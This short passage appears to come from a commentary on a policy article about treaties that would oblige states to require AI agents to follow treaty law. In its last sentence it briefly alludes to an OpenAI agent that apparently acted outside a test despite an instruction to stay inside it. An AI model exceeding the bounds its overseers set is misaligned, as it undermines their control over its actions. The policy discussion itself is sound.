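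The article mostly leaves aside agents that companies run, though it suggests that a treaty could oblige states to pass laws requiring treaty-following agents. Such laws might stop a criminal from using a commercial agent against a hospital, because the agent would refuse. They would do less about agents like OpenAI's, which already had an instruction to stay inside the test.
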